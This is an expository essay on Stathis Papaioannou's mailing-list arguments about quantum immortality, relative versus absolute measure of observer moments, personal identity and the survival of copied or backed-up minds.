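# Stathis Papaioannou on quantum immortality, many worlds and first-person measure

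## The question and the terms of the debate

Quantum immortality is the claim that, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, a person should always expect to go on experiencing, because some continuation of that person always exists. The claim depends on what a person should expect to experience when the world is about to split into two branches, one in which they die and one in which they live. One answer is an even chance of survival, as with a coin toss. Another is certain survival, since nobody experiences a branch that has no living version of them in it. Stathis Papaioannou, a long-standing contributor to an email forum called the everything-list, favoured the second answer, with some qualifications, in posts between 2005 and 2009. Papaioannou's reasons concern any copies of a person, whether produced by quantum branching or by a machine.

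### Many worlds and branch weight

In quantum mechanics, the state of a physical system can be a superposition of several alternatives, each with a number called its amplitude. On the older textbook account, a measurement collapses the state, so that one alternative becomes the outcome and the rest disappear. Hugh Everett III, the American physicist who originated the many-worlds interpretation, proposed to drop the collapse and recover the usual predictions without it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics* explains.

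The physicist Max Tegmark works through a simple case in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1997). An observer measures the spin of a silver atom, which can come out "up" or "down", and the atom starts in an equal superposition of the two. The observer is a physical system too, so the same equation governs atom and observer together, and it takes them to this state:

(1/√2) |up, observer sees up⟩ + (1/√2) |down, observer sees down⟩

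Each part contains an observer who sees a definite result rather than a blur, and both observers remember the same moment just before it. Contact with air, light and everything else nearby soon stops the two parts from interfering with each other, a process physicists call decoherence. From then on, each part, called a branch, develops like an ordinary world, as the philosopher David Wallace explains in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026).

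The weight of a branch is its squared amplitude, here 1/2 for each. Physicists normally interpret this weight as the probability of the outcome, which is known as the Born rule. Weight is different from the number of branches. An atom with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has two possible outcomes, but measuring many such atoms does not give each result half the time. Wallace denies that there is a definite number of branches, because a description with 100 of them becomes one with 10,000 at a finer scale, and the ratios between kinds of branch may change as well. This matters for arguments about copies, because a duplicating machine would produce a countable number of people, whereas "more copies" in quantum mechanics can only mean more weight. Contributors to the everything-list move between the two cases rather freely.

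### From quantum suicide to quantum immortality

Tegmark's paper also contains the best-known version of quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which the observer's life depends on the outcome of a quantum measurement. A "quantum gun" measures the spin of a particle each time someone pulls the trigger. It fires a bullet if the result is "down" and only clicks if the result is "up". Ten pulls with a sandbag in front of the barrel give a random-looking run of bangs and clicks, whichever interpretation is right. The experimenter then puts her head in front of the barrel and has an assistant pull the trigger ten more times.

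If measurement collapses the state, the experimenter should expect perhaps a click or two and then nothing. If many worlds is true, the first pull leaves two branches of equal weight, one in which she is alive and heard a click and one in which she is dead. Tegmark reasons that only one observer has perceptions both before and after the pull, so she should expect to hear "click" with certainty, on that pull and every later one. After ten clicks she could reject collapse at a confidence level of about 99.9 per cent. But the assistant has killed her in every branch except one with 1/1,024 of the original weight, so she could convince hardly anyone else.

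The reasoning needs special conditions, which Tegmark later set out in a note that Bruce reprints in *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004). The random event must be a quantum one. Death or unconsciousness must come before the person can become aware of the result. The device must also be virtually certain to kill, because the person could otherwise survive with injuries. Bruce illustrates the last condition with a lottery player who arranges for a machine to kill them instantly unless their one-in-100-million ticket wins. If the machine has even a 1 per cent chance of maiming the player instead, the odds are about a million to one that a surviving player will be poor and maimed.

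Quantum immortality needs no apparatus, because ordinary causes of death also have improbable alternatives. The philosopher David Lewis made this argument in a June 2001 lecture, which Bruce recounts. When a person steps in front of a truck, there are branches of minute weight in which one extra photon on the retina prompts a warning in time, or the surrounding air molecules happen to push the body sideways and soften the blow. If such a branch always exists, and if people should expect only branches in which they survive, then they should expect to survive everything. Lewis took no comfort from this, because survivors can mostly expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death".

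In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) reduces the claim to a single condition: every moment of a person's experience has at least one next moment, so there is no last one. Turchin adds that most objections concern the further assumption that a next moment is enough for immortality. Tegmark resisted Lewis's extension for a different reason, that ordinary dying is gradual and a mind can pass through states of less and less awareness until hardly anything remains. In the later book *Our Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark retreated further and gave even the experimenter at the gun only the normal chance of survival.

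The thought experiment predates the quantum gun. The physicist Euan Squires described a quantum Russian roulette in a 1986 book, and Hans Moravec and Bruno Marchal published their own versions soon afterwards. Turchin notes that Everett never stated the conclusion publicly, and the evidence for and against his believing it is secondhand. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (Mallah, 2009) argues against the idea but reports that Everett believed it, possibly as early as 1957. Of Everett's biographers, Eugene Shikhovtsev says he firmly believed that consciousness follows whatever path avoids death, while Peter Byrne thinks it unlikely that he held such a view.

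Supporters of many worlds remain divided over quantum immortality. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, calls the two camps immortalists and mortalists, and counts Wallace, Sean Carroll and David Papineau among the mortalists. O'Brien attributes much of the disagreement to an ambiguity in the question "What should I expect?" It can mean "What will happen?", in which case the branch where the person dies has half the weight. It can also mean "In which futures should I expect to find myself?", which excludes that branch because it has no survivor. Papaioannou's posts are mostly about this second question.

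### Observer moments and two kinds of measure

The everything-list discusses the problem in terms of observer moments and their successors. An observer moment is a single brief experience of one observer, treated as the unit that makes up a life. Turchin suggests that it lasts a few tens of milliseconds. A successor is an observer moment that contains the present one as its immediate remembered past. In the measurement of the silver atom, the moment before the result has two successors, one with a memory of seeing "up" and one with a memory of seeing "down". In the quantum gun experiment, the moment before the result has only one successor, because a dead observer has no observer moments.

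Contributors use the term "measure" for an observer moment in two senses. Absolute measure is how much of that observer moment there is in all of reality, whether one counts copies or adds up branch weight. Relative measure is each possible successor's share among all the successors of the present observer moment.

Suppose a person faces three outcomes with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and the third is fatal. The two successors have absolute measures of 0.3 and 0.1. Their relative measures leave out the fatal 0.6, so they are 0.3/0.4 = 3/4 and 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. If survival were a hundred times less likely, the absolute measures would fall to 0.003 and 0.001, but the relative measures would still be 3/4 and 1/4.

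Mortalists dispute the step of dividing by 0.4 instead of by 1. O'Brien reports that Papineau criticises a similar argument for "premature renormalisation". A survivor can be certain afterwards of having survived, but the argument applies this certainty to an earlier time, when survival had only its ordinary weight. O'Brien answers that this criticism presupposes an objective chance of survival, whereas on many worlds every outcome occurs, and the dispute is about how a person should turn weights into expectations. The calculation doesn't settle the dispute, because people can calculate a relative measure without agreeing to let it guide their expectations.

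### Two rules for sampling oneself

Under the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), one should reason as if one's present observer moment were a random draw from all observer moments, weighted by absolute measure. Under the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), one should reason as if one's next observer moment were a random draw from the successors of the present one, weighted by relative measure.

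The two rules give very different results for the quantum gun. Under the relative rule, the shrinking weight does not matter, because the moment of hearing a click has a relative measure of 1 at every pull. Under the absolute rule, a person is 1,024 times as likely to find herself at the moment just before the first pull as at the moment just after the tenth, so she would have reason to be surprised if she found herself at the later one.

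Jesse Mazer, a regular contributor to the list, thought that a final theory could use both relative and absolute measure. In a message of 9 June 2005, quoted by Standish (2005) in *Re: Many Pasts? Not according to QM*, he compared observer moments to tanks that constantly pump water into one another. In the same system of tanks, the amount of water in a tank corresponds to absolute measure, and the ratio between the flows from one tank into two others corresponds to the relative measures of two successors.

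Russell Standish, a mathematician in Sydney, accepted the tank example but not the conclusion drawn from it. He agreed that an absolute measure on observer moments can exist alongside a relative measure on the transitions between them. But he objected that the two assumptions are about self-sampling. Under each, a person treats their own observer moment as a sample from a different measure, and nobody can do both for the same moment. In Standish's version of the relative assumption, the absolute measure applies only to the birth moment, which has no predecessor, and every later moment is reached by a transition from the one before.

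In a reply the next day, Mazer (2005), in the same thread, tried to remove the conflict by giving each rule its own moment, the absolute rule for the current one and the relative rule for the next. Mazer also required the water level in every tank to stay constant. For any observer moment X, this gives

P(X) = Σ P(Y)·P(Y→X)

where the sum runs over every observer moment Y, including X itself. Here P(Y) is the absolute probability that Y is one's current moment, and P(Y→X) is the probability that X follows Y. Under this condition, someone who did not know which moment was current would assign X the same probability of coming next as of being current.

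Mazer's equations show that the two sets of numbers can be consistent. They are a weaker answer to Standish, because people know something about their current moment, and the rules give different predictions once they use that knowledge. In Mazer's own example, a Mazer moment and a Standish moment might have about equal absolute measure, but given that the present moment is Mazer's, another Mazer moment is far more likely to follow. So Mazer too relies on relative measure to predict what comes next. The absolute rule still makes it unlikely that a typical observer moment includes memories of extreme old age. To reconcile that with endless experience, Mazer accepted "immortality with amnesia", in which a dying mind might grow steadily simpler and then develop into a different person with no memory of the earlier life.

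Youness Ayaita saw no categorical difference between the absolute and relative rules, since restricting attention to some subclass of observer moments leads naturally from the first to the second. The disagreement is then about when that restriction is justified. In the thread *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), Bruno Marchal remarked that the relative rule, unlike the absolute one, implies immortality, at least formally. This implication holds only if there is always a successor, which many worlds or some other sufficiently large reality must supply. Relative measures add up to 1 whenever there are successors, but if there were none, the rule would have nothing to sample.

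### The everything-list and Papaioannou's posts

The forum began in January 1998, when Wei Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, invited readers to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. Dai's suggested topics included how to assign probabilities to the universe one is in and how to predict the future from there, so the list was meant from the start to cover puzzles about which observer one should expect to be.

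Standish and Marchal were the main defenders of the relative rule in the exchanges that concern Papaioannou. Marchal's arguments start from the hypothesis that a person could survive with an artificial brain, which Marchal calls "comp". Hal Finney worked from the absolute side. In *UDASSA*, King and Ravid quote Finney's description of a theory that combines an absolute selection rule with a "universal distribution", which gives simpler structures more weight. Jacques Mallah, an early participant, returned in February 2009 to defend the paper arguing against quantum immortality, in a thread that Standish (2009) had opened with a harsh review of it. Quentin Anciaux objected in that thread that an absolute measure over all observer moments makes no sense.

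Papaioannou's contributions are short replies in threads, and no paper sets out the position. In June 2005, Papaioannou (2005) responded to the water tanks example in *RE: Many Pasts? Not according to QM* by saying that relative measure is important and absolute measure makes no difference to the observer, then asked in a parenthesis whether this was "a rejection of the ASSA". That November, Papaioannou listed three possible answers to the coin-toss question in an exchange preserved in Marchal (2005), *Re: Quantum Immortality and Information Flow*. In a one-paragraph reply to Mallah in the 2009 thread, Papaioannou asked whether an adult, whose observer moments have less measure than a four-year-old's, should feel "more thinly spread". Because each post responds to someone else's wording, and the posts are sometimes years apart, a reader has to piece the position together and cannot assume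 that Papaioannou still relied in 2009 on a remark from 2005.

On the most natural reading, Papaioannou holds that what a person should expect next depends only on the relative measures of the successors of the present observer moment, and that the total number or weight of copies makes no difference to the person's experience. On this view, a person who loses copies survives as long as one successor remains, which is always the case if many worlds is true.

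## What makes a later person the same person

If people should expect to become one of their successors, then becoming a successor must count as surviving. In November 2005, Papaioannou considered whether it does, using the example of a coin toss that splits the world. The person dies instantly in one branch and lives on in the other. Papaioannou listed one half, one and zero as possible values for the chance of living from the person's own point of view, and favoured zero. In the terms of *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, mortalists would say one half and immortalists would say one.

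Papaioannou wrote that "all first person experiences are transient, all branches are dead ends". On this view, each observer moment ends, and nobody travels from it into another, even in the branch where no one dies. But the moments of an ordinary life come in an order, which creates the illusion that the probability of survival is one.

Marchal thought that zero was too strong. In his example, a doctor offers a patient an artificial brain but says the chance of dying is one, so the patient refuses. The doctor then explains that the chance of dying is one with or without the operation. This doesn't help the patient, who wants to know whether the "illusion" will last as it does after any other successful operation. Marchal added that Papaioannou's ordering of the moments is already an "accessibility relation", the logicians' term for a rule about which worlds can be reached from a given world.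 So Papaioannou could not keep the order and also say that no world is accessible from any other.

Papaioannou accepted that continuity of identity might be an illusion, but he thought it was an important one, like the motion in a film. The projector shows a series of still images, but it matters to the audience that they come fast enough to look like movement. He added only that the accessibility relation presupposes a theory of personal identity, and that some people on the list might still answer one half.

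After this concession, zero can no longer guide any decision, since it is the same for a safe operation and a botched one. All that remains is the claim that nothing deeper than their order connects the moments of a life.

### Moments with no link between them

Papaioannou also held that two moments can seem to be consecutive frames of one life even with no physical or informational connection between them. Marchal objected that if a person can survive with an artificial brain, there must be some informational connection, though a purely mathematical one. Papaioannou explained that "informational connection" meant a transfer of information by some physical process. Normally a single brain produces successive moments and carries information between them, while a teleporter would carry it differently. Either process is enough for a feeling of continuity, but neither is necessary, because suitable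 moments could occur at random in different parts of the multiverse and the experience would be the same.

The argument relies on the fact that a person's sense of what has just happened is part of the present experience. An experience with the same content therefore feels the same whatever caused it. However, this shows only that nobody could notice a missing causal link, and people can fail to notice things that matter. Someone who wakes up with a false memory of having written a novel notices nothing wrong, but did not write it. We normally call something a memory only if the remembered event helped to cause it, whereas Papaioannou requires only that a successor seem to remember.

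The cinema comparison is less helpful here, because an audience sits outside the film and loses the story if the frames are shuffled. Papaioannou recognised this difference. An outside observer could not pick out the frames from the noise without an explicit order, but a conscious moment has no audience, so each frame must contain its own impression of what came before.

Papaioannou defended the same view at greater length in late 2010 on a forum called PersonalIdentity. His opponent, who posted as Heartland (2010) in *2010 check-up*, thought that a life is one continuous process that probably ends for good if it ever stops. Papaioannou said that an exact copy that arose by chance after death would be just as good as one made from stored information, and that a causal link matters only because a copy is much less likely to arise without one.

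### Tomorrow's person

Mallah challenged the claim about transient moments in the 2009 thread that Standish opened. He offered several definitions of a person, including a chain of causes and a single observer moment. Papaioannou provisionally chose the observer moment, but also said that an observer in one minute of a simulation would certainly become the observer in the next. Mallah replied that this was a contradiction, because if a person is an observer moment, then the moments in the next minute are other observer moments, "not you".

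Papaioannou answered that the same could be said of everyday life. The person who wakes up in his bed tomorrow will be "some guy who thinks he's me", with the same memories, personality and physical characteristics. In his view, everyone lives only transiently, and survival is a question of how to keep the illusion going, which quantum immortality would do indefinitely.

This answer treats ordinary and unusual successors alike, so anyone content with the ordinary kind has no obvious reason to reject a copy or a distant lookalike. It does not prove that tomorrow's person is the same person. A reader could accept the comparison and conclude that nobody survives the night, but Papaioannou relies on the fact that hardly anyone thinks of going to sleep as dying. The comparison fails if ordinary successors have something that the unusual ones lack.

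Brent Meeker, another contributor to the thread, suggested that continuity might be that something. Meeker thought Papaioannou was generalising Zeno's paradox, and that the puzzle arises from first cutting a life into separate moments and then asking what joins them. If continuity is fundamental instead, a person could really differ from someone who has the same memories but no continuity with that person's past. Meeker allowed that this continuity need not be temporal and might be causal.

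Papaioannou first replied that it makes no difference whether life is continuous or discrete, because one can call future versions of oneself different people in either case. A forecast that Papaioannou will wake up at home tomorrow therefore means only that somebody enough like Papaioannou will. Mallah answered "Exactly", but the two disagreed about whether the number of similar people matters.

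Papaioannou's second reply was a thought experiment in which you learn that you have always had a disease that interrupts the required continuity whenever you sleep. Papaioannou asked whether you would now be afraid to go to bed, and whether your heirs should receive your property the next morning. Papaioannou thought it absurd to answer yes, and most people would probably agree.

Meeker's joking reply, "Who has this disease?", raises a real difficulty. The story is about one person who has been ill for a lifetime, but if continuity is what makes someone the same person, there is no such patient, only a series of people who each last a day. A defender of continuity could accept this and explain our reactions differently, since it would be sensible for each day's person to inherit the previous one's house and friends.

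What the disease interrupts also matters. If it interrupts only consciousness, a defender of bodily continuity has nothing to explain, because the body lives through the night. If it severs every causal connection, the patient's memories are accurate each morning only by coincidence. This second illness is much stranger than the story suggests, so intuitions about it are less reliable.

### New matter in the same pattern

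Papaioannou's other argument in the 2009 thread starts from the fact that almost all the matter in a person's body is replaced over months or years, yet the person still feels like the same person. Papaioannou concluded that preserving the pattern making up the brain preserves the important part, whether one calls it mind, consciousness or soul.

The turnover of matter is a good argument against the view that people are particular collections of atoms. But it does not show that keeping the same pattern is enough to make a later person the same person, because gradual replacement preserves more than the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) describes the view that each of us is a human organism and persists as one. The philosopher Eric Olson, who defends this view, thinks of an organism's life as an event that constantly takes in new particles and expels old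 ones while maintaining the body's structure. On this account, replacement is part of how an animal stays the same animal, and a copy made of fresh matter elsewhere does not continue that animal's life.

In the seventeenth century, John Locke distinguished being the same human being from being the same person. A human being remains the same while the same life continues through changing particles, but a person remains the same as far as the same consciousness reaches. If a prince's consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, he would be the same person as the prince but not the same man. Papaioannou is close to Locke on persons. Animalists deny that we are persons in any sense separable from the animal.

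Heartland raised a different objection, that survival depends on the mind's continued activity. Heartland argued that neurons can get new atoms while the mind keeps running, just as someone can replace a router without breaking an internet connection. On this view, sleep is harmless because the process continues at a lower level, whereas freezing the brain stops it. Papaioannou replied by imagining a connection that switches off for a millisecond every second, on hardware designed to cope with the gaps. One could say that the connection dies every second and a new one replaces it, but it would work exactly like a continuous connection, which is all that users care about.

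Heartland thought that this missed the point, because a copy may feel that it has survived, but the original no longer exists and feels nothing. Papaioannou replied that people are already in that position if they consist of "a series of short-lived instances", and that death would come only when the copies stopped coming. Papaioannou maintained that they agreed on the facts and differed only in how they felt about them, but Heartland denied that there is any physical causal connection between an original and a copy. Papaioannou answered that there must be one, or the information needed to make the copy could not reach it. Their main disagreement was over whether survival requires an unbroken process. Heartland regarded this as a matter of fact, and Papaioannou as a matter of definition and of what people care about.

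### Parfit's reductionism

In the 2009 thread, Papaioannou suspected that the quarrel with Mallah was really about personal identity, and asked whether Mallah accepted what the philosopher Derek Parfit calls the "reductionist" theory. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* describes Parfit's contrast between the intuitive, non-reductive view, on which identity is a "further fact" beyond a person's psychological and physical characteristics, and the reductive view, on which it is just a matter of certain psychological or physical patterns.

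In another thread, *Open Individualism and Self Interest*, Papaioannou asked a question that shows the appeal of reductionism. Suppose he told you that this morning he woke up as you and you woke up as him, but everything else was exactly the same. What evidence, subjective or objective, could count for or against this? If none could, a further fact about who is who seems to make no difference to anyone's life.

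Reductionism alone does not establish Papaioannou's view, though. Someone can reject the further fact and still deny that being copied counts as survival, because the relevant pattern could be physical, such as the continued life of a particular body. Papaioannou also goes further than Parfit, whose account of psychological continuity requires later mental states to depend causally on earlier ones and so excludes a lookalike that arose at random.

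Parfit's view also raises the question of why anyone should want to survive. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* follows Parfit in arguing that personal survival matters only if the non-reductive view is true. Papaioannou thought the wish to survive needs no such support. In a December 2005 message that Marchal quotes, he wrote that our belief about identity is "just our belief", not scientifically or philosophically "right". Under different selection pressures, we might have evolved to identify with a group or a swarm.

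Papaioannou made the same point to Heartland by comparing the feeling of survival to the warmth of the sun. The sun will still feel warm even if astronomers tell us that it is 150 million kilometres away, or that it is only a projection. Likewise, people who learn that they die and are replaced every second will still want the feeling of survival. If someone could show that identity had not been preserved, Papaioannou would conclude that identity was not what mattered in survival.

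This position is consistent, but Papaioannou admitted that it gives no way to show that someone with other preferences is mistaken. If Heartland would be upset to learn that a stream of consciousness had been interrupted, Papaioannou conceded, nothing could be done about it. This is a problem for quantum immortality, which Turchin makes conditional on a "copy-friendly" theory of personal identity. If such a theory reflects what people care about, someone who does not care about copies has no reason to take comfort in them.

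### Saved and restarted minds

Many people trust gradual replacement of the brain's parts more than a procedure that scans the brain, destroys it and runs the result on a computer. If preserving the pattern is enough to preserve the person, the two differ only in their engineering. Papaioannou told Heartland that destroying a brain is normally a disaster because the pattern is lost with it, but he called that loss "just a technical problem". If the pattern and suitable hardware to run it both survived, he said, destroying the brain "would not be such a disaster".

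Papaioannou had given a more precise example to Mallah in the 2009 thread. An observer lives in a virtual reality program, and two computers run the same minute of experience in parallel, from 5:00 to 5:01. An operator then saves the data to disk, switches both machines off and carries a copy to a third computer, which runs the minute from 5:01 to 5:02. Papaioannou thought that an observer who knew all this at 5:00 should expect with certainty to experience the later minute. From inside the program, the observer could not notice that the hardware had changed or that nothing had been running for a while.

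Heartland's strongest reply to such cases was that they confuse extending a life with preserving what someone values. A soldier who dies to save a country preserves something precious but does not live to see the result. In the same way, Heartland argued, a person who enters a destructive uploading chamber saves their memories but dies. Papaioannou answered that an upload creates at least the illusion that the person has survived, whereas the soldier's country does not. Papaioannou also held that suddenly losing all memories and sense of self would be equivalent to death, even if the brain kept working.

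### Backups that double forever

A mind that can restart from a file can also have backups, and enough backups might make it immortal even without many worlds. Papaioannou and Mazer discussed this in April 2005, in a thread called *many worlds theory of immortality*. Papaioannou tried to express Mazer's argument mathematically. In this version, an uploaded person lives on a network with unlimited resources, and the number of copies doubles every period, reaching 2^n after n doublings. In each period, every copy has a chance k of deletion from murder, hardware failure or any other cause. If at least one copy survives, the network restores the rest from memory. If none survives, the person suffers what Papaioannou called "Real Death".

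When the copies face independent risks, the chance of losing all 2^n of them in one period is k^(2^n). The chance of lasting forever is therefore

P = (1 − k)(1 − k²)(1 − k⁴)(1 − k⁸)…

Papaioannou believed this was between 0 and 1 but did not calculate it. For k = 1/2 it is 1/2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 255/256 and so on, or about 0.35. Nearly all the danger comes in the first three periods, when there are few copies.

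Papaioannou then let k vary at random from one period to the next and argued that Real Death would become certain. Arbitrarily long runs of k very close to 1 could occur, and these would push the product towards zero. Later periods could not raise it again, because no factor in the product is greater than 1.

Mazer objected that wiping out a larger population would require a k closer to 1, which was less likely. Mazer also thought it unrealistic for all the copies to share the same k in a given period. Whether survival was possible might depend on the probability distribution, and nobody could be sure without doing the maths. Two days later Papaioannou conceded that Mazer had defended his position better. Papaioannou still suspected that a varying k would ruin the model, and that even if it worked, it would describe a shrinking proportion of the worlds in which the person remained alive.

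Neither of them did the calculation in these messages, but a simple version of it is short. Suppose that all the copies share one k, drawn afresh each period and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value of k^(2^n) is then 1/(2^n + 1), so the average chance of getting through the period is 2^n/(2^n + 1). Because the draws are independent, these averages multiply:

1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 8/9 × … ≈ 0.21

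Random variation makes survival less likely than a constant k of 1/2 does, but death is not certain. The numbers illustrate Mazer's reason. With 1,024 copies, k must be above about 0.9993 before the network is more likely than not to lose them all, and a uniform draw is that high only about once in 1,500 periods. With a million copies, a draw high enough to make that likely occurs about once in 1.5 million periods. If each copy draws its own k independently, as Mazer preferred, the chance of lasting forever returns to 0.35.

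Mazer was also right that the distribution matters. Papaioannou's conclusion would hold if values extremely close to 1 were common enough, for example if the chance of a draw within 1/2^n of 1 fell only in proportion to 1/n. A simpler way to make death certain is to add a fixed chance per period, however small, of losing every copy at once. If that chance is one in 1,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 periods is below one in 20,000, and it keeps falling towards zero over further periods however many copies there are.

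Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, reached the same conclusion about common risks in a more general analysis. They also found that a person needs far fewer copies than doubling would produce. If the risks are independent, a number of copies that grows logarithmically with time can be enough to give some chance of surviving forever. When each copy has a 50% chance of being destroyed in each period, one suitable schedule requires only about 34 copies after a million periods.

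Papaioannou's endless doubling is physically impossible because copies take up mass and energy and cannot spread faster than light, so their number can grow at most with the cube of time. But Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks shared by all copies to dominate in practice, including faults in the system that is supposed to detect and replace lost copies. Several independent management systems would reduce that danger. No number of backups would help against what they call "the ultimate common-mode risk", the possibility that matter eventually becomes too unstable to store information.

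## What to expect after being copied

Someone who accepts that a copy can continue their life still has to decide what to expect when several copies are about to have different experiences. The answer that Papaioannou gave in June 2005 was to go by relative measure alone. As a formula, if the present moment has successors with measures m₁, m₂, …, mₙ, then

P(successor i comes next) = mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

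Here m is a number of copies if a machine does the copying, and branch weight in the quantum case.

In a reply to Hal Finney soon afterwards, Papaioannou compared two scenarios involving torture. In the first, a coin toss decides whether Papaioannou or another person is tortured. In the second, Papaioannou splits into two copies, one of whom is tortured. Papaioannou put the chance of experiencing torture at 50% in both cases and saw no reason to prefer either, except that it would be disturbing to have a double who knew all one's secrets and could use one's bank account.

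The formula gives 1/2 for the split. If many worlds is true, a quantum coin toss also produces two successors of equal weight. Papaioannou therefore thought that being copied would feel no different from ordinary life, in which people already have the impression of a single continuous history.

The 50% describes only what to expect. In a single world, the coin toss may spare everyone who has Papaioannou's memories, but the split certainly won't. Someone who cares about all their successors could therefore accept the 50% and still prefer the coin toss.

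### Finney's case for making copies

Finney thought the two cases differed because copying increases a person's measure and tossing a coin does not. That April, Finney had explained that when a world branches, its measure is shared among the branches, so the total stays the same, but copying a mind within one world doubles the mind's measure. Finney found the same difference in Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that universes generated by longer programs have less measure. A branch needs extra information to specify how the coin fell, whereas a deterministic universe can duplicate a mind without a longer program.

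Mazer asked whose measure we should compare the doubled measure with. If a machine copied the whole planet, nobody's measure would change relative to anyone else's. Finney replied that copying a planet was wildly impractical, but that uploads might have to deal with duplication every day. That is a fair point about which cases matter in practice, but it doesn't identify anything the copied person would notice.

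In June, Finney added an evolutionary argument. Copying is much like reproduction, so people who wanted copies would take up more of the universe's resources, and the desire would spread. People adapted to copying would rather have one of their two copies tortured than face even a small chance of torture without being copied. They would work as hard to gain a copy as we would to avoid dying.

Papaioannou replied that people often act against this principle. Richer societies use more birth control and have smaller families, and very few men want thousands of children. Papaioannou also asked why nobody was demonstrating for unrestricted human cloning if copying was such a bonus. These examples are weak evidence against Finney, who was describing a society that had lived with copying for a long time. Birth control is recent, and evolution has had little time to respond.

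Papaioannou also replied that "ought" should not be derived from "is", which is a stronger objection. Finney had claimed to predict both how people would behave and how they should, but natural selection can explain a preference without justifying it. However, Papaioannou regarded our ordinary sense of identity as a product of selection too, so he could not call Finney's people who love being copied mistaken either.

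Finney also denied that there is any fact about what to expect. He held that the only facts are what each person remembers at each moment and how many such people there are. Papaioannou agreed that those are the facts, and added that everyone already knows what being replaced by a copy is like because the body gradually replaces its matter. They agreed about what would happen, but Finney's facts do not include a 50% chance of anything, so Papaioannou needs a further rule to derive an expectation from them.

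### A Monday with a trillion times the measure

Papaioannou argued for leaving absolute measure out of that rule mainly by asking what it would be like to have more of it. Suppose a person's measure on Monday is a trillion times what it was on Sunday, and falls back on Tuesday. Papaioannou asked whether the person would get stuck in Monday, find time slowing down or differ in any way from the low-measure people nearby. Some critics had said the person would be much more likely to find themselves alive on Monday, but Papaioannou could not see what this meant, since Monday lasts only 24 hours. Nor could anyone detect their own absolute measure, because copies that could tell themselves apart would not be having the same observer moment.

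A companion puzzle, which George Levy quotes in full, puts a person in a locked room with a light that alternates between red and green every ten minutes. In one state the person is alone, and in the other there are 10^100 perfectly synchronised copies, each in an identical room. God explains this in a letter and asks which colour goes with which state. The light is red, and the person reasons that they are almost certainly in the larger group, so red must be the crowded state. Before they can write this down, the light turns green, and the same reasoning favours green.

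Papaioannou's answer was to toss a coin, since the person spends half their time in each state. But this depends on how one scores the guesses. If everyone always guesses "crowded", nearly all the guesses are right, because nearly all of them are made in the crowded state. If one follows a single life through the changing colours, half of that person's guesses are right. The puzzle makes the second way of scoring attractive, but doesn't show that the first is wrong.

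Standish pointed out that a person who remembered the light's colour on arrival should bet heavily that it was the colour of the crowded state. Papaioannou agreed, because at that point one has to consider all the possible arrivals together. Absolute measure therefore matters for a person's "initial introduction into the world", an important exception to the claim that it makes no difference.

The Monday argument was a response to Mazer's water tanks, in which the water level stands for absolute measure. It does not refute Mazer, because Mazer and Papaioannou would give the same forecast to someone who knew it was Sunday. They would disagree about someone who woke up not knowing what day it was. Under Mazer's absolute rule, Monday would be a trillion times more likely than either neighbouring day, and the fact that Monday lasts only 24 hours does not count against this.

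Mazer's model also makes such a Monday hard to produce, though neither of them said so in this exchange. If each day is one tank with a constant water level, Sunday's tank can supply no more water than it holds, so almost all of Monday's water must come from other tanks or stay in Monday's tank from one step to the next. Drawing it from other tanks would require people with other pasts to forget them and acquire memories of this Sunday, while keeping it in Monday's tank would mean being stuck in Monday without noticing.

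### Copying in stages

Papaioannou had agreed that if a teleporter sends a person to both Washington and Moscow, and one copy wakes in Washington and ten in Moscow, the person has about a 90% chance of waking in Moscow. Finney then devised a harder test, in which one copy wakes in each city and the Moscow copy becomes ten an hour later. The person in Moscow then experiences an event E. Finney asked whether the traveller should expect E with a probability of 50% or 90%.

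Papaioannou said the traveller has a 50% chance of waking in Moscow, and whoever wakes there is certain to experience E. He insisted the timing was crucial. Finney also imagined alternating days of high and low measure, and suggested it might make sense to schedule pleasant events for the high-measure days. Papaioannou thought expectations should be the same for both.

Levy, who also rejected absolute measure, noted that the answers to such puzzles depend on which two points one compares. Comparing the moment before teleportation with the moment after gives 1/2 for Moscow, while comparing that same earlier moment with one more than an hour after teleportation gives 10/11. Papaioannou always takes the next moment and works forward from there.

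A more extreme example that is not in the posts shows the drawbacks of this choice. A machine splits a person in two, and one copy will be tortured. A minute later, the machine splits the other copy into 99. Papaioannou's rule gives a 1/2 chance of torture, but if the machine had made all 100 copies at once, the chance would have been 1/100. One person suffers and 99 do not in both cases, yet someone who followed the rule should strongly prefer the single split. The chance of torture also drops abruptly from 1/2 to 1/100 when the gap between the splits becomes too short to contain an observer moment.

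Papaioannou could reply that the two procedures differ because only the slower one includes a moment when just two copies exist. But Papaioannou also held that the moments of a life are connected by nothing deeper than their order, and if so, it is hard to see why that moment should matter so much.

People who tested the rule would have another reason to doubt it. Suppose every copy goes through the two-stage procedure 100 times. About 98% of the final copies would remember no more than three episodes of torture, although under the rule they should have expected about 50. Papaioannou could object that counting copies at the end reintroduces absolute measure. That defence is consistent, but almost everyone who followed the rule would still remember a long run of failed predictions.

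In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Wei Dai proposed considering the measure of the outcomes one cares about instead of "my" measure. The two are proportional until people can copy minds, which Dai thought explained the intuitive appeal of the absolute rule. On Dai's approach, it makes no difference whether the machine works in one stage or two, because the outcome is the same. But this approach leaves open what anyone should expect to experience.

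### Branch weight and timing

Quantum branching avoids the problem as long as nobody dies. Suppose a quantum event gives the tortured and untortured branches a weight of 1/2 each, and the untortured branch then splits into 99 equal branches. Each of the 99 has a weight of 1/198, so their total is still 1/2. A single event with the same 100 weights would give the same chance of torture. When Finney asked how to calculate the odds of moving from one moment to another, Standish told him to use the Born rule, which gives the same chance in both cases.

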